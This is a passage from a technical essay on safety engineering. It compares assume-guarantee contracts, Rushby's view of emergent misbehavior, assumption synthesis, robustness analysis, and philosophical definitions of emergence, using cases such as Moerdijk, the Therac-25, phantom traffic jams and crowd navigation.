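Many of Leveson's cases involve operators, managers and regulators, so the contract-based reply needs models of them too. An operator's inputs are displays and alarms, and the outputs are commands. Components may also have internal variables, which can represent the operator's beliefs (called the process model in STAMP). An analyst could then write a contract such as "if the display shows the true temperature, the operator stops the heating within two minutes of an alarm". In the fire study, firefighters and headquarters were components in the same simulation as the fire engines.

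The method can work well for organizations, because much of what they owe one another is already in writing. In Walkerton, private laboratories replaced the government laboratory that had tested the town's water. Suppose the government laboratory's contract had guaranteed that it would report dangerous bacteria to the ministries, and that officials took silence to mean clean water. The private laboratories made no such guarantee, so their contract would not have refined the old one. A refinement check would have shown this before the replacement, but only if someone had written down the duty to report instead of leaving it as a habit of the old laboratory.

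A guarantee is less dependable when the component is a person. Benveniste and colleagues regard contracts as a technical counterpart to the legal agreements between manufacturers and suppliers, with a specific party responsible for each part. A brake supplier can test its brakes and redesign them if they fall short. No supplier guarantees a pedestrian's behavior, and an operator's guarantee is the analyst's prediction of what a trained person will do.

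A contract that wrongly predicts what operators will do can also hide a hazard. At Moerdijk the operators did not use the manual trip switches. If their contract had guaranteed that they would, an analyst could have proved the plant safe and, after the explosion, said that the operators broke their contract. Leveson asks why continuing to heat the reactor seemed right to them, given their displays and instructions. A contract that records only what operators should do doesn't explain this, and it makes a design problem look like a human failure.

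The analyst can avoid this by guaranteeing less about the operator's behavior. If the contract allows an operator to respond after ten minutes or not at all, the rest of the plant has to remain safe in either case. This is good engineering practice, and composition shows exactly what the machinery must then guarantee. But if the model allows an operator to press any button at any time, few plants will pass, and the analyst has to exclude some actions. Each exclusion is a judgment about what people will do, and the analyst may exclude the mistake that causes the next accident.

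Probabilities offer a compromise, since a model can include an operator who responds late in one run out of fifty. Legay and colleagues mention that probabilities can represent human knowledge, weather and traffic. When no distribution is known, Arnold and colleagues use the uniform one, which makes every value in a range equally likely. For a person's response time, this gives precise probabilities with no evidence behind them. Errors can also cluster. A confusing alarm may delay every operator in the control room at once, but a model that draws each delay independently will make that combination look very rare.

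People also change what they do in response to the system. DANSE allows for change by repeating the analysis whenever the set of components or their connections changes. That works when a city buys fire engines, because somebody records the purchase. But if crews gradually come to expect false alarms and set out more slowly, the components and connections look the same, and nothing prompts a new analysis.

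## The intermediate view: unforeseen interactions as ignorance that analysis can reduce

The slower fire crews would be missing from the analysis because nobody had thought of them. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, attributes all failures of this kind to ignorance. Like Leveson, he accepts that a system can fail after engineers have verified both its parts and its design. But he thinks engineers can find out where their ignorance lies and reduce it.

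A verified system may fail because of a requirement nobody thought of. Engineers prove properties P, Q and R, then discover in operation that they also needed S. Trying to prove S would have revealed the failure. The ambulance stuck behind vehicles that never collide is an example. Such requirements are easy to miss because they often use terms that apply only to the whole system.

It may also fail because of an interaction nobody thought of. Engineers prove that A and B together deliver P, and that A and C together deliver Q. When all three run together, something C does disturbs A and B, and P fails:

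A ∥ B ⊢ P and A ∥ C ⊢ Q, but A ∥ B ∥ C ⊬ P,

where ∥ stands for components running together. A and B might be the two cars, and C a third car that pulls in between them.

Under the rules of composition described earlier, adding C should not be able to break P. Composition intersects sets of behaviors, so anything A, B and C do together is also something A and B can do together, and the proof of P already covers it. If C breaks P anyway, either the models of A and B left out an effect that C has on them, or the proof relied on an assumption about the surroundings that C violates. Rushby also calls these cases "overlooked assumptions" and says they are why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete airplanes and engines.

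### Closing pathways and controlling behavior

Some unforeseen interactions happen through a pathway nobody meant to create. For example, a faulty program might write into another program's memory, or keep the processor so busy that the other program never runs. In other cases, engineers built the pathway on purpose but it carries something unexpected, as when the Mars lander's touchdown sensor sent a false touchdown signal.

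For unintended pathways, Rushby recommends partitioning. Older airliners had separate computers for the autopilot and the flight management system, so a faulty autopilot could send the flight management system bad data but could not stop it from calculating. In newer aircraft, many critical functions share computers and networks, and partitioning restores the old separation. On a processor, a small layer of software called a separation kernel keeps each program out of the others' memory and processing time. On a network, extra devices limit when or how often each component can transmit. Engineers specify which components may communicate, in a configuration that runs to many megabytes.

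Even verified software needs partitioning, because neighboring components may be faulty and a stray particle can flip a bit in a correct program. Partitioning also lets engineers add a component without losing the properties they have proved, since the new component has no unlisted way to affect the old ones. But partitioning alone only prevents information from flowing where it shouldn't, so it can't ensure that a message on a permitted channel is correct.

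Rushby recommends wrappers and monitors for unexpected behavior on a known pathway. A wrapper restricts a component to the interactions its job requires. On the Navy test flight, a wrapper that passed firing commands only to the dummy missile would have blocked the live launch, even if nobody knew that the software could substitute missiles. A monitor watches for violations of a safety property and shuts the component down when it finds one. The shutdown turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which helps if a backup can take over but not if the component is a lander's only descent computer. Engineers still have to verify that the intended interactions are correct.

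Rushby makes one exception, for pathways through the plant (the physical machinery that the computers control). His example is Concorde's tires and fuel tanks, whose interaction a separation kernel could not have prevented. In 2000 a tire burst as a Concorde took off from Paris, debris struck the wing, a fuel tank ruptured and the fuel caught fire, killing 113 people.

The exception covers a large share of the hazards that concern Leveson. At Moerdijk, the closed flare line affected the reactor through the piping. Road vehicles affect one another through the space they share. The free spaces in Bozga and Sifakis's proof partition the road only by a rule, which a driver can break by cutting in. A separation kernel, by contrast, makes it impossible for a program to write outside its own memory.

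### Finding the assumptions of a self-checking pair

The usual way to combine proofs requires foresight, because each component must guarantee what the other assumes. Teams that design their components without knowing of each other are unlikely to manage this. Rushby instead proposes designing one component first and then working out what it needs from its surroundings.

He calls this assumption synthesis. Engineers begin with no assumptions and run a model checker, a tool that searches a model for runs that break a requirement. The tool usually finds one. The engineers identify the circumstance that caused the failure, add an assumption that rules it out, and run the tool again. They repeat this until the tool can prove that the model meets the requirement.

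Rushby demonstrates the method on a self-checking pair, a common protection against random hardware faults. A distributor, which may be just a solder joint, delivers an input x to two identical processors, and each calculates a command f(x). A checker compares the two results, passes one on if they agree, and raises a fault flag if they differ. The model also contains an ideal processor that never fails and always receives the true input. The requirement is that whenever the flag is down, the pair's output equals the ideal one. The processors and the distributor may produce any wrong value, but Rushby assumes for simplicity that the checker never fails.

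The search produces four counterexamples:

| What goes wrong | Faults needed | Effect of the later redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Both processors fail and give the same wrong result | Two | None |
| The distributor sends one processor a wrong input; the other processor fails and gives a matching result | Two | Less likely |
| The distributor sends two healthy processors different wrong inputs, and their results match | One | Eliminated |
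| The distributor sends both processors the same wrong input | One | None |

Each row gives one assumption, that its combination does not occur. With all four assumptions, the tool proves that the pair works.

The case of two healthy processors with different wrong inputs is the hardest to foresee. Suppose f controls a cooling valve and opens it fully at any temperature above 100 degrees. The true temperature is 90, which calls for a half-open valve, but the distributor sends 110 to one processor and 150 to the other. Both processors output "fully open", and the checker passes on the wrong command because the two outputs match. Rushby considers such a fault quite plausible. A bad solder joint can weaken the voltage so that one processor reads a 1 where the other reads a 0.

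A simpler model would probably leave out this case. A conventional model checker needs a specific function for f, and an engineer sketching a design might choose f(x) = x + 1, which never gives the same result for two different inputs. In Rushby's tool, f can be any function, so the search includes functions like the valve control.

The counterexample also suggests a redesign in which each processor sends the checker its input as well as its result. The checker then receives 110 and 150 and raises the flag. This works because healthy processors report their inputs correctly. A failed processor might misreport its input, so the redesign makes the second case in the table less likely but does not eliminate it.

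Rushby treats the cases that need two faults as improbable. He says designers need to worry about the remaining case, in which the distributor sends the same wrong input to both processors. A random fault is unlikely to cause this, but a systematic fault could.

Some of this reasoning relies on facts outside the model. Two simultaneous faults are improbable only if the processors fail independently, which requires separate power supplies and locations. Rushby also sets aside strong radio fields, which could upset both processors at once. The ideal processor calculates the same f as the real ones, so if a requirement nobody thought of makes f the wrong way to control the valve, all three produce the same output and the tool finds nothing.

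Rushby calls assumption discovery the dual of hazard analysis. In the self-checking pair, each counterexample describes a circumstance that a hazard analyst would want to find, and its negation is an assumption. (Rushby uses "hazard" for the circumstance itself, which in STPA would be part of a causal scenario.) An STPA team and a verification team can therefore help each other, because a scenario on one team's list gives the other an assumption to check. The lists will differ because STPA analysts can write down scenarios that the formal model has no terms for, such as a laboratory that stops reporting bacteria.

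### Weakest assumptions

An engineer who adds assumptions one at a time may rule out more environments than necessary. The weakest assumption is the least restrictive condition on the environment under which a component still meets its guarantee. For the following car in a hard stop, the weakest assumption is the condition given earlier, that the gap plus the lead car's stopping distance is at least 30 m, because the cars collide whenever the total is smaller. The team that builds the following car can publish this condition without knowing anything about the lead car.

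If the component is a finite state machine, software can find the assumption automatically. Rushby suggests L*, a general algorithm that learns a state machine from the answers to queries. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) describes its use for two components, M₁ and M₂, and a required property P:

1. L* proposes a sequence of actions by M₁'s surroundings, and a model checker tests whether M₁ satisfies P when that sequence occurs. If it does, the sequence belongs in the assumption.
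2. After enough of these queries, L* builds a candidate assumption A, which is itself a state machine.
3. The model checker tests whether M₁ satisfies P in every environment that A allows, and whether A allows everything M₂ can do. If both are true, M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.
4. Otherwise the tool produces a counterexample, which either corrects A or shows that the two components really do violate P.

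The algorithm works toward the weakest assumption but often stops before reaching it. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) explains that the goal is to prove or disprove P for a particular pair of components, and a stricter assumption that M₂ satisfies is enough for that. A supplier who wants to know every environment in which a part is safe has to run the algorithm until it reaches the weakest assumption.

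Weakest assumptions are also useful when one component is too hard to verify. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) considers systems where a neural network interprets the sensor data. The method first checks the rest of the system assuming perfect perception, which exposes any errors in the controller. It then computes the weakest assumption that the rest of the system makes about the network's outputs, and a monitor can check the outputs against this assumption during operation.

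### How far the environment can deviate

Eunsuk Kang of Carnegie Mellon University and several colleagues use weakest assumptions to measure how much unexpected behavior a design can tolerate. Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020), in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, start with the environment E that the designers expect and compute the weakest assumption W. The robustness of the design is the set of behaviors that W allows and E does not:

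Δ = W \ E.

The paper compares two protocols for sending messages over a channel. The naive protocol relies on a perfect channel, while the alternating bit protocol labels messages alternately 0 and 1 and resends each until the matching acknowledgment arrives. The software groups deviations that begin at the same point with the same unexpected action. It finds 4 groups that the naive protocol tolerates and 107 that the alternating bit protocol does.

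The ratio exaggerates the difference, because losing a message labeled 0 and losing one labeled 1 count as separate groups. But the groups are informative. Lost, duplicated or corrupted messages explain 99 of the 107. In the other eight, the sender receives an acknowledgment that the receiver never sent, and nobody had known that the protocol could tolerate this.

Zhang and colleagues expected the naive protocol to tolerate nothing, but it tolerated some corrupted bits. This was because the requirement was only that inputs and outputs alternate, not that the bit received match the bit sent. The analysis revealed this unwritten requirement, but only because a person found the result surprising.

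Another example is a radiation therapy machine similar to the Therac-25. An operator selects X-rays by mistake, presses the up key, selects the electron beam, confirms and fires. If the machine is still changing modes, it delivers the far stronger X-ray beam without the part that spreads it out. In a redesign, the fire key works only after the mode change is complete. The redesigned machine tolerates every operator deviation that the original does, plus three more types.

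*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) compares a model of the Therac-25 with one of its predecessor, the Therac-20. Both machines are safe if the operator follows the normal procedure, so ordinary verification does not distinguish them. The Therac-20 tolerates more deviations from that procedure because its hardware blocks the X-ray beam until the protective part is in place. Changing the Therac-25's software to block the keyboard until the part is in place makes the two machines equally robust.

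This result weakens Leveson's claim that formal verification would have prevented none of the accidents she has seen. The software satisfied the safety requirement when the operator followed the procedure, but varying the operator's actions revealed a fatal flaw. However, the modelers worked from Leveson's published investigation of the accidents, so they knew that the up key and the time the machine takes to change modes both mattered, and included both in the model.

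### The search stays within the model's terms

These methods can find a missing assumption only if the model can express it. Meira-Góes and colleagues define a deviation as an extra transition between existing states of the environment model, triggered by an existing action. They leave additional states to future work. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) presents a search for small changes that make a learned controller fail. In its simulated car example, the search varies two numbers, chosen by the engineers, that scale the car's steering and speed commands. The method in *Static Analysis Under Non-Deterministic Program Assumptions* (2026) selects from a finite list of candidate assumptions that the user supplies.

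Even within these limits, there may be far too much to search. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, describe a factory cell with one machine and a buffer that holds one part. The model's six states and three actions allow 2¹⁰¹ sets of extra transitions, most of them physically impossible. Shih and colleagues therefore ask a language model which transitions could really happen. It lists 18, and an exhaustive check shows that the controller tolerates 15 of them together. In one that it does not tolerate, a part stays in the buffer after the release action, so the controller admits another and the buffer overflows.

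The check is exact for those 18 transitions but does not cover any realistic fault that the language model left out. It may also miss faults that the formal model cannot express. The language model's training data might describe parts that jam halfway out of a buffer, but the language model cannot add that deviation to the list if the formal model has no state for a jammed part.

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, writes that misunderstood requirements or assumptions seem to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, which is close to Leveson's view. He regards such mistakes as outside the scope of formal verification. Within that scope, he worries most that engineers may formalize something incorrectly, so that a sound proof "may not mean what we think it means". He advises them to challenge the model by trying to prove statements that ought to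 follow from it and checking that attempts to prove false ones fail. This can expose a mistake in what they wrote, but an engineer who has not thought of a variable is unlikely to think of a challenge that involves it.

Engineers can partly compensate by leaving some variables unconstrained. In a model that calculates the gap from the positions of two cars, no counterexample can involve a third car. If the gap may instead jump to any value at any moment, the tool will find a run in which it drops from 25 m to 10 m. The engineers then learn that they had assumed this could not happen, even if nobody has thought of a car cutting in. But they still have to choose which variables to leave unconstrained. If the same model fixes the follower's braking at 7.5 m/s², the search will never find a run in which an icy road reduces it.

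## Whether a hazard is emergent only relative to a model

Rushby blames unexpected failures on ignorance, and he also claims that what counts as emergent depends on the models and theories people have. If so, a hazard is emergent only to analysts whose model doesn't explain it, and they can remove the emergence by improving the model. Leveson and other systems theorists treat emergence as a property of the system that would remain however good the model became. Both sides draw stronger conclusions about what contracts can do than their definitions support.

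### Emergence as departure from a model

Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist, and Peter Cariani, a systems theorist, defined emergence relative to a model before Rushby did. *Detection and emergence* (Bonabeau and Dessalles, 1997) describes the idea as a sequence in which a model predicts a system's behavior correctly, the system then departs from the prediction, and the modeler has to find a new model. The emergence is syntactic if the new model only relates the existing variables in a new way, and semantic if it needs an observable nobody had been measuring.

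The Moerdijk explosion could be either. If the engineers' model already had variables for the liquid, the catalyst and the temperature, they could have repaired the model by adding a rule that the liquid and the catalyst react and release heat. To also predict when the reaction becomes possible, they would have needed a new variable for the catalyst's composition.

Bonabeau and Dessalles conclude that emergence lies entirely with the observer. Someone walking through a European city can't see the fractal pattern of its streets, which a satellite photograph reveals, but the city is the same in both cases.

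Rushby's example is a traffic jam. If every car in a model drives at the speed its driver prefers, the model has no jams, and real jams look emergent. The modeler can add a rule that in heavy traffic a faster car can't overtake a slower one and has to brake. More detailed models even predict phantom jams, which form with no obstacle on the road.

A small calculation shows how a phantom jam can form. Suppose a line of cars is traveling at 15 m/s and each driver slows by 10% more than the driver in front. The first driver touches the brake and loses 1 m/s. The second loses 1.1 m/s, the third 1.21 m/s, and the nth loses

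1.1ⁿ⁻¹ m/s.

For the 30th car, the formula gives a speed loss of 15.9 m/s, which is more than the car's speed, so it stops on an open road and becomes a hazard to everyone behind it. An analyst who models only two of these cars sees the follower lose 1.1 m/s, which looks harmless.

Rushby says that such qualities are emergent until someone explains them, after which they are resultant, meaning that they follow straightforwardly from the parts. In a 2013 revision of the talk, Rushby limits this claim to weak emergence and adds that an emergent quality need not be unpredictable. Chemists, for example, predicted reactions reliably before quantum mechanics explained them.

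Defining an emergent hazard as a departure from a model is both too broad and too narrow. Read literally, the definition includes Jackson's worn lift, which coasts 10 inches when the engineers expected 8, although the fault lies in a single part. But it excludes the 10 m gap between the two cars as soon as an engineer models both of them, although the gap is as dangerous as before. The definition is useful for recognizing when an analysis has failed, but it doesn't pick out the hazards that come from interaction.

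### Weak and strong emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau distinguishes three grades of emergence by how hard it is to get from the parts to the whole. Axelsson (2022), in *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence*, explains them for engineers:

- A nominally emergent property has no meaning for a single part, but an analyst can calculate it from the arrangement of the parts.
- A weakly emergent property follows from the parts and their interactions, but an analyst has to simulate the system to derive it.
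- A strongly emergent property does not follow from the parts and their interactions, even in principle.

The gap between two cars is only nominally emergent, because an analyst finds it by subtracting one position from the other. The phantom jam above is also easy to derive, since it has a one-line formula. If drivers differ, change lanes and watch several cars ahead, there may be no formula and the analyst may have to run the simulation.

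Proofs can still be possible when a system shows weak emergence. The standard example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Yet some facts about every pattern are easy to prove. A dead cell can come alive only if it has live neighbors, so a pattern can spread by at most one cell per step, and a cell 11 squares from the nearest live cell must stay dead for at least 10 steps.

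Safety proofs usually have this second form. Bozga and Sifakis can prove that no two of twenty vehicles will collide within ten minutes, even though they can't predict where each vehicle will be by then. A particular safety property can therefore be provable even when the system's detailed behavior is weakly emergent.

Strong emergence would be a barrier to capturing hazards in contracts, because no model of the parts and their interactions could predict the hazard. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, explain why strong emergence is hard to accept. If physicists have a theory that correctly predicts what particles do, but a whole made of those particles does something the theory rules out, then the theory is wrong or incomplete for that whole, and the natural response is to correct it. Carroll and Parola think such a failure is conceivable but hard to imagine,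 even for the human brain.

Rushby uses "strong" more loosely, for cases where it isn't obvious how to compute the behavior of the whole, so he can say that adding details to a model often explains strong emergence.

Nobody in the dispute over contracts claims that collisions or reactor explosions are strongly emergent in Bedau's sense. Axelsson reports that the philosopher David Chalmers accepts only one example of strong emergence, consciousness. Even if Chalmers is right, this makes little difference to contracts that include people, because an analyst describes what a driver does without trying to derive it from neurons.

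Axelsson adds that, in practice, engineers have to treat a property as though it were strongly emergent if a simulation would take too long or if nobody can measure the state of all the parts. They can still relate it to other properties of the whole. For example, traffic engineers can measure how often jams form at a given density of cars and use that relationship without modeling individual drivers.

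### Scope and the observer

In *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, Ryan (2006) defines emergence using scope and resolution instead of levels, aiming to separate facts about the system from limits of the observer. He argues that the usual definition, in which an emergent property appears at a higher level of organization, is circular because theorists often identify the levels by their emergent properties. The scope of a description is the set of components and the stretch of time it covers, and its resolution is the finest difference it can represent.

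Ryan calls a property emergent if it is present in a macrostate M but absent from a microstate μ, where M has a broader scope, a coarser resolution, or both. He then changes scope and resolution one at a time.

Suppose only the resolution differs. Some map C turns the detailed description into the coarse one:

M = C(μ).

Anyone who can detect the property in M can therefore detect it in μ by applying C first. The property looked emergent because the observer hadn't found the map or couldn't compute it. Ryan calls this weak emergence and, like Rushby, considers it a limitation of the observer.

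If only the scope differs, the property can be genuinely new. Ryan's example is a Möbius strip, a band given a half twist and joined at the ends so that it has only one side. If you build one from triangles and remove enough of them to cut the band, the remaining piece has two sides, and examining it more closely would not reveal the one-sidedness of the whole strip.

The short gap between the cars is new in the same way. It is present only when the scope includes both cars, regardless of what anyone knows. In the phantom jam, the 30th car stops but none of the first 29 do, so a description of only those 29 contains no stationary car.

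Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, think that specifying an observer's vantage point leaves out what the observer knows. They compare a flock of starlings with a light show in which 400 drones form the image of a bird. Engineers tend to call the drones a swarm because of the image they form, but biologists refuse because of how they form it. An observer who sees only positions may be unable to tell whether each drone reacts to its neighbors or follows a script.

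Whether drones follow a script or react to one another matters for safety. If one drone drifts off course, scripted neighbors will fly on and may hit it, while reactive neighbors may move aside and disturb others in turn. Vega and Nowzari show that observers classify a system according to what they know, but it doesn't follow that the hazard itself depends on the observers' knowledge, because how the drones would respond is a fact about the drones.

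### A classification for systems of systems

Hermann Kopetz, a computer engineer in Vienna, helped Rushby with the talk on emergent misbehavior, but he later chose an objective definition with Bondavalli and other colleagues in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*. They study networks of independent systems that combine computers with physical machinery. They call a phenomenon emergent if and only if it is of a new kind compared with the properties the parts have in isolation. A phenomenon is resultant if it can be explained with only the concepts that describe the isolated parts. The definition does not depend on surprise, so an emergent phenomenon stays emergent after someone explains it.

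Their standard case is deadlock. For example, one type of process in a seat reservation system might lock the payment record and then the seat, while another locks the seat and then the payment record. Either type runs correctly forever on its own. If both run together, one process may hold the payment record while waiting for the seat, and the other may hold the seat while waiting for the payment record. The system then stops for good.

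Kopetz and colleagues say that deadlock is fully explained but unpredictable even in theory, because two processes may request the same lock at exactly the same instant and the hardware then settles the race unpredictably. This limits predictions of when a deadlock will occur, but a model checker can still find that one is possible by examining both outcomes of the race. Engineers can rule out this deadlock by making every process take the locks in the same order.

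The classification then depends on whether emergent behavior is beneficial or detrimental and whether designers expected it. Expected and beneficial behavior is the purpose of the design. For example, a group of at least 3k + 1 clocks can keep correct time even when k of them are faulty. Unexpected benefits also occur, such as the alternating bit protocol's tolerance of acknowledgments that the receiver never sent. Designers can prevent detrimental behavior that they expect, so the dangerous category is behavior that is both detrimental and unexpected.

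For Kopetz and colleagues, the aim of design is to move phenomena out of the dangerous category as knowledge grows. Deadlock has already moved out of it. It baffled engineers when computers first ran several programs at once, but students now learn how to prevent it. This is essentially Rushby's view in different terms. Knowledge changes whether engineers expect the phenomenon, and once they do, Rushby would say that it has stopped being emergent.

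Kopetz and colleagues conjecture that emergent phenomena are likely when a causal loop connects the parts and the whole, as when drivers form a jam that then holds them back. Designers can therefore search the planned flows of information for loops and cascades. The search is incomplete when a supplier's interface hides what happens inside a part. It also misses hidden channels, which are influences through the shared environment that neither the sender nor the designers know about. Kopetz and colleagues conclude that even a thorough analysis of the design can't find every mechanism.

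### Safety goals with an unknown term

Jennifer Black and Philip Koopman, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University, describe the issue in terms of specifications. The safety goal of an automated car might be "no collision", but a brake controller has no variable for a collision, only for commands, pressures and wheel speeds. Someone has to translate the goal into subgoals that the brakes, steering and engine can each meet.

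Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, give mathematical definitions of when such a translation is complete. In simplified form, a system goal G is composable if it is equivalent to its subgoals taken together:

G ⇔ g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ.

If the goal is emergent, the subgoals may need an additional term that nobody has identified:

G ⇔ g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ ∧ X.

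The engineers' task is then to make X as small as possible. Black and Koopman identify special cases in which an emergent goal can be partly decomposed.

In the two-car example, the cars can collide even if both meet their subgoals for braking and reaction time. The missing term X is the follower's weakest assumption, which is that in a hard stop the gap plus the lead car's stopping distance is at least 30 m. Once engineers know X, they can add it as a condition on a component or as an assumption about the road.

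Rushby thinks the approach rests on an impoverished view of how local goals combine when components interact. The criticism is fair if each subgoal may refer only to its own component's variables. An assume-guarantee contract can refer to the gap and the other car's braking, so composition can recover some of what a list of separate subgoals leaves out. But a contract can't include an influence that nobody has identified, and X is a useful reminder that a decomposition may be incomplete.

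Black and Koopman tested their subgoals on an implementation of a semi-autonomous car. They derived subgoals for the main subsystems using Indirect Control Path Analysis, their method for tracing which components affect a safety goal, and then monitored both the system goals and the subgoals while the car ran. In some runs the car violated a system goal and no subsystem monitor reported a problem. By the definition above, X was false in those runs, so meeting the subgoals was not enough to meet the original goal. In other runs the subsystem monitors detected a violation of a system goal. Monitoring at both levels also revealed some safety-related errors that a person testing the car might not notice.

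The experiment supports both sides to some extent. Local subgoals caught real violations of system-level safety, which counts against the idea that component-level checks are useless for emergent properties. But only a monitor for the whole system revealed the violations that the local monitors missed. It required no information about the cause, because it only had to detect that the car had violated the goal.

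An analysis can miss a hazard in this way when two well-designed features conflict. The CPS Workshop's *Safety Critical Design Process (& ISO 26262)* (2011), to which Koopman contributed, gives the example of a car ahead that speeds up to avoid a merging vehicle. In the car behind, adaptive cruise control speeds the car up to follow, while collision avoidance tries to slow it down. Each feature is safe when it operates separately, and checking either one alone won't reveal the conflict.

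### What each definition proves

From the relative definition, a defender of contracts may infer that emergent hazards are no obstacle, since any of them can go into a model. The premise is plausible. For every known hazard h, engineers can build some model M that contains it:

∀h ∃M (M contains h).

But to prove a system safe before it operates, they need one model, available in advance, that contains all the hazards:

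∃M ∀h (M contains h).

The second statement doesn't follow from the first. Engineers can now build models of the Mars lander and the Moerdijk plant that contain the hazards, but that doesn't show that anyone would have thought of the hazards in time. Rushby doesn't draw the stronger conclusion, since he expects widespread emergent misbehavior to be inevitable and recommends designing systems that can adapt to it.

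A systems theorist may make a similar leap from the objective definition. If a hazard is new compared with the isolated parts, Leveson is right that nobody can find it by studying those parts in isolation. But it doesn't follow that nobody can derive it from a model of the parts and their interactions. Ryan and Kopetz et al. both define novelty by comparison with isolated parts or a narrower scope, so their definitions allow for such a derivation, which only strong emergence would rule out.

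So the choice of definition resolves very little of the dispute. Both sides can agree that the 10 m gap is a property of the pair of cars and that an analyst who models the pair can find it. They still disagree about how often analysts will include the right things in their models before an accident, which no definition can determine.

### Unmodeled, uncomputable and inexpressible hazards

It is more useful to ask why a particular analysis missed a hazard. There are at least three possible reasons, each with a different remedy.

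The hazard may be unmodeled, meaning that the model has the necessary variables but leaves out a relation between them. Kopetz and colleagues describe an alarm network in an industrial plant, where the sender resends any message that goes unacknowledged for too long. This works while alarms are rare, but one serious fault can trigger a shower of alarms. Messages are then delayed, which causes more resending, until the network collapses just when the operators need it. A designer who assumes that alarms arrive independently will miss this hazard. The remedy is to drop that assumption, since the model already has the variables it needs.

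A hazard may also be uncomputable in practice, when the model contains everything needed to derive it but the derivation takes too much work. Phantom jams can be hard to derive in this way when drivers vary. If each of 20 drivers chooses once a second whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate, there are 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, possible runs in ten seconds. An analyst can't check them one by one, and a sample may miss the few that lead to a jam. More computing power helps a little, but a better proof method may help much more, as the induction over free spaces did for collisions.

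Finally, a model may lack the vocabulary to express a hazard. Kopetz and colleagues mention attacks on smart cards that measure the electromagnetic emissions of the card's processor. Suppose engineers model the card as a program that receives and sends bits, and prove that no message reveals the secret key. The proof can be correct and the attacker can still obtain the key, because the model has no variable for electromagnetic emissions. No search within the model will find the attack until someone adds a new observable, as in semantic emergence.

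Phantom jams can belong to any of these groups, depending on the model. A model of one car can't represent a jam. A model of many cars that pass through one another leaves out the relation between cars that causes jams. A realistic model of a whole city may contain the jam but take too much computation to explore.

To find out which reason applies after an accident, investigators would need a copy of the model as it was beforehand and a record of what happened. They could then make these checks in order:

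1. Try to describe the accident in the model's variables. If they can't, the hazard was inexpressible.
2. Check whether the model allows the recorded sequence of events. If it doesn't, the hazard was unmodeled, and the step at which the model and the record part ways shows which assumption was wrong.
3. If the model allows the sequence, check whether the sequence breaks any written requirement. If it does, the analysts missed something that their own model contained, and running a longer search on the old model would show whether computing effort was the obstacle.

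The third check can also reveal a missing requirement. The DANSE fire model, for example, at first had no contract against losing a whole district.

Investigators often lack the records for these checks. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, and shares in some large companies briefly traded for a penny. Kopetz and colleagues consider this Flash Crash explainable in principle, but six years later there was still no conclusive explanation, because the trading firms' algorithms were secret and nobody had a complete record of the order of events. Nobody can tell whether a good model of the market would have included the crash, so it is weak evidence for any view of emergence. Kopetz and colleagues recommend that systems record their exchanges with precise timestamps so that investigators can reconstruct the sequence.

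Even a complete record doesn't show whether anyone could have foreseen the accident. Investigators need evidence free of hindsight to judge that. The fertilizer plant comparison came close, because the STPA team worked without knowing about the fire. In a stronger test, an STPA team and a verification team would both work from the old documents for many plants, including some that never had an accident, and investigators would count the real hazards and false alarms on each list. They would also record whether each hazard the verification team missed needed a new variable or only a new relation. If most needed only a new relation, engineers could find many of them by leaving existing variables unconstrained. If most needed a new variable, better search would help much less, and the better method would be whichever one leads people to think of new variables.

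## What a proof may assume about other road users

Even if engineers have thought of every variable that matters, including the third car and its position in the next lane, they still have to decide what its driver may do. In an adversarial model, the driver may do anything the car physically can. In a law-abiding model, the driver does only what traffic rules permit, and in a cooperative model, the driver also makes room for others. Allowing more behaviors makes the proof cover more of real traffic, but it may also leave the engineers' own car with fewer provably safe moves.

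### Why an adversarial model can rule out all motion

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider a car on a highway with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. If the other cars may do anything, one of them can swerve into the middle car, and its driver can't rule this out. Avoiding being boxed in would mean "staying in the parking lot". *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) deals with the same problem in testing by using only critical scenarios in which a safe response exists, so that any collision is the autopilot's failure.

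The same difficulty arises in reactive synthesis, where software builds a controller from a specification. The software models the task as a game between the controller and an adversarial environment. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (2021) describes a robot that shares lanes with a human. The software reports that no controller can meet the specification, because the human can always move into the robot's lane.

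A robot can also get stuck when nobody is trying to obstruct it. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, describe robots that freeze in crowds because their planning software rates every way forward as unsafe. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better prediction of where people will go is not enough to solve this. If the robot knows everybody's path exactly but treats those paths as fixed, each extra person takes up some of the remaining floor, and a dense enough crowd leaves no clear path. Uncertainty makes this worse by enlarging the area that people might occupy. An adversarial model is at least as restrictive, because those fixed paths are among the behaviors it allows.

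People get through such crowds because they make room for one another. Friends walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, but they usually move apart for someone coming toward them. Trautman therefore predicts the paths of the robot and the people jointly. The software starts with a separate prediction for each of them. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

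1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²).

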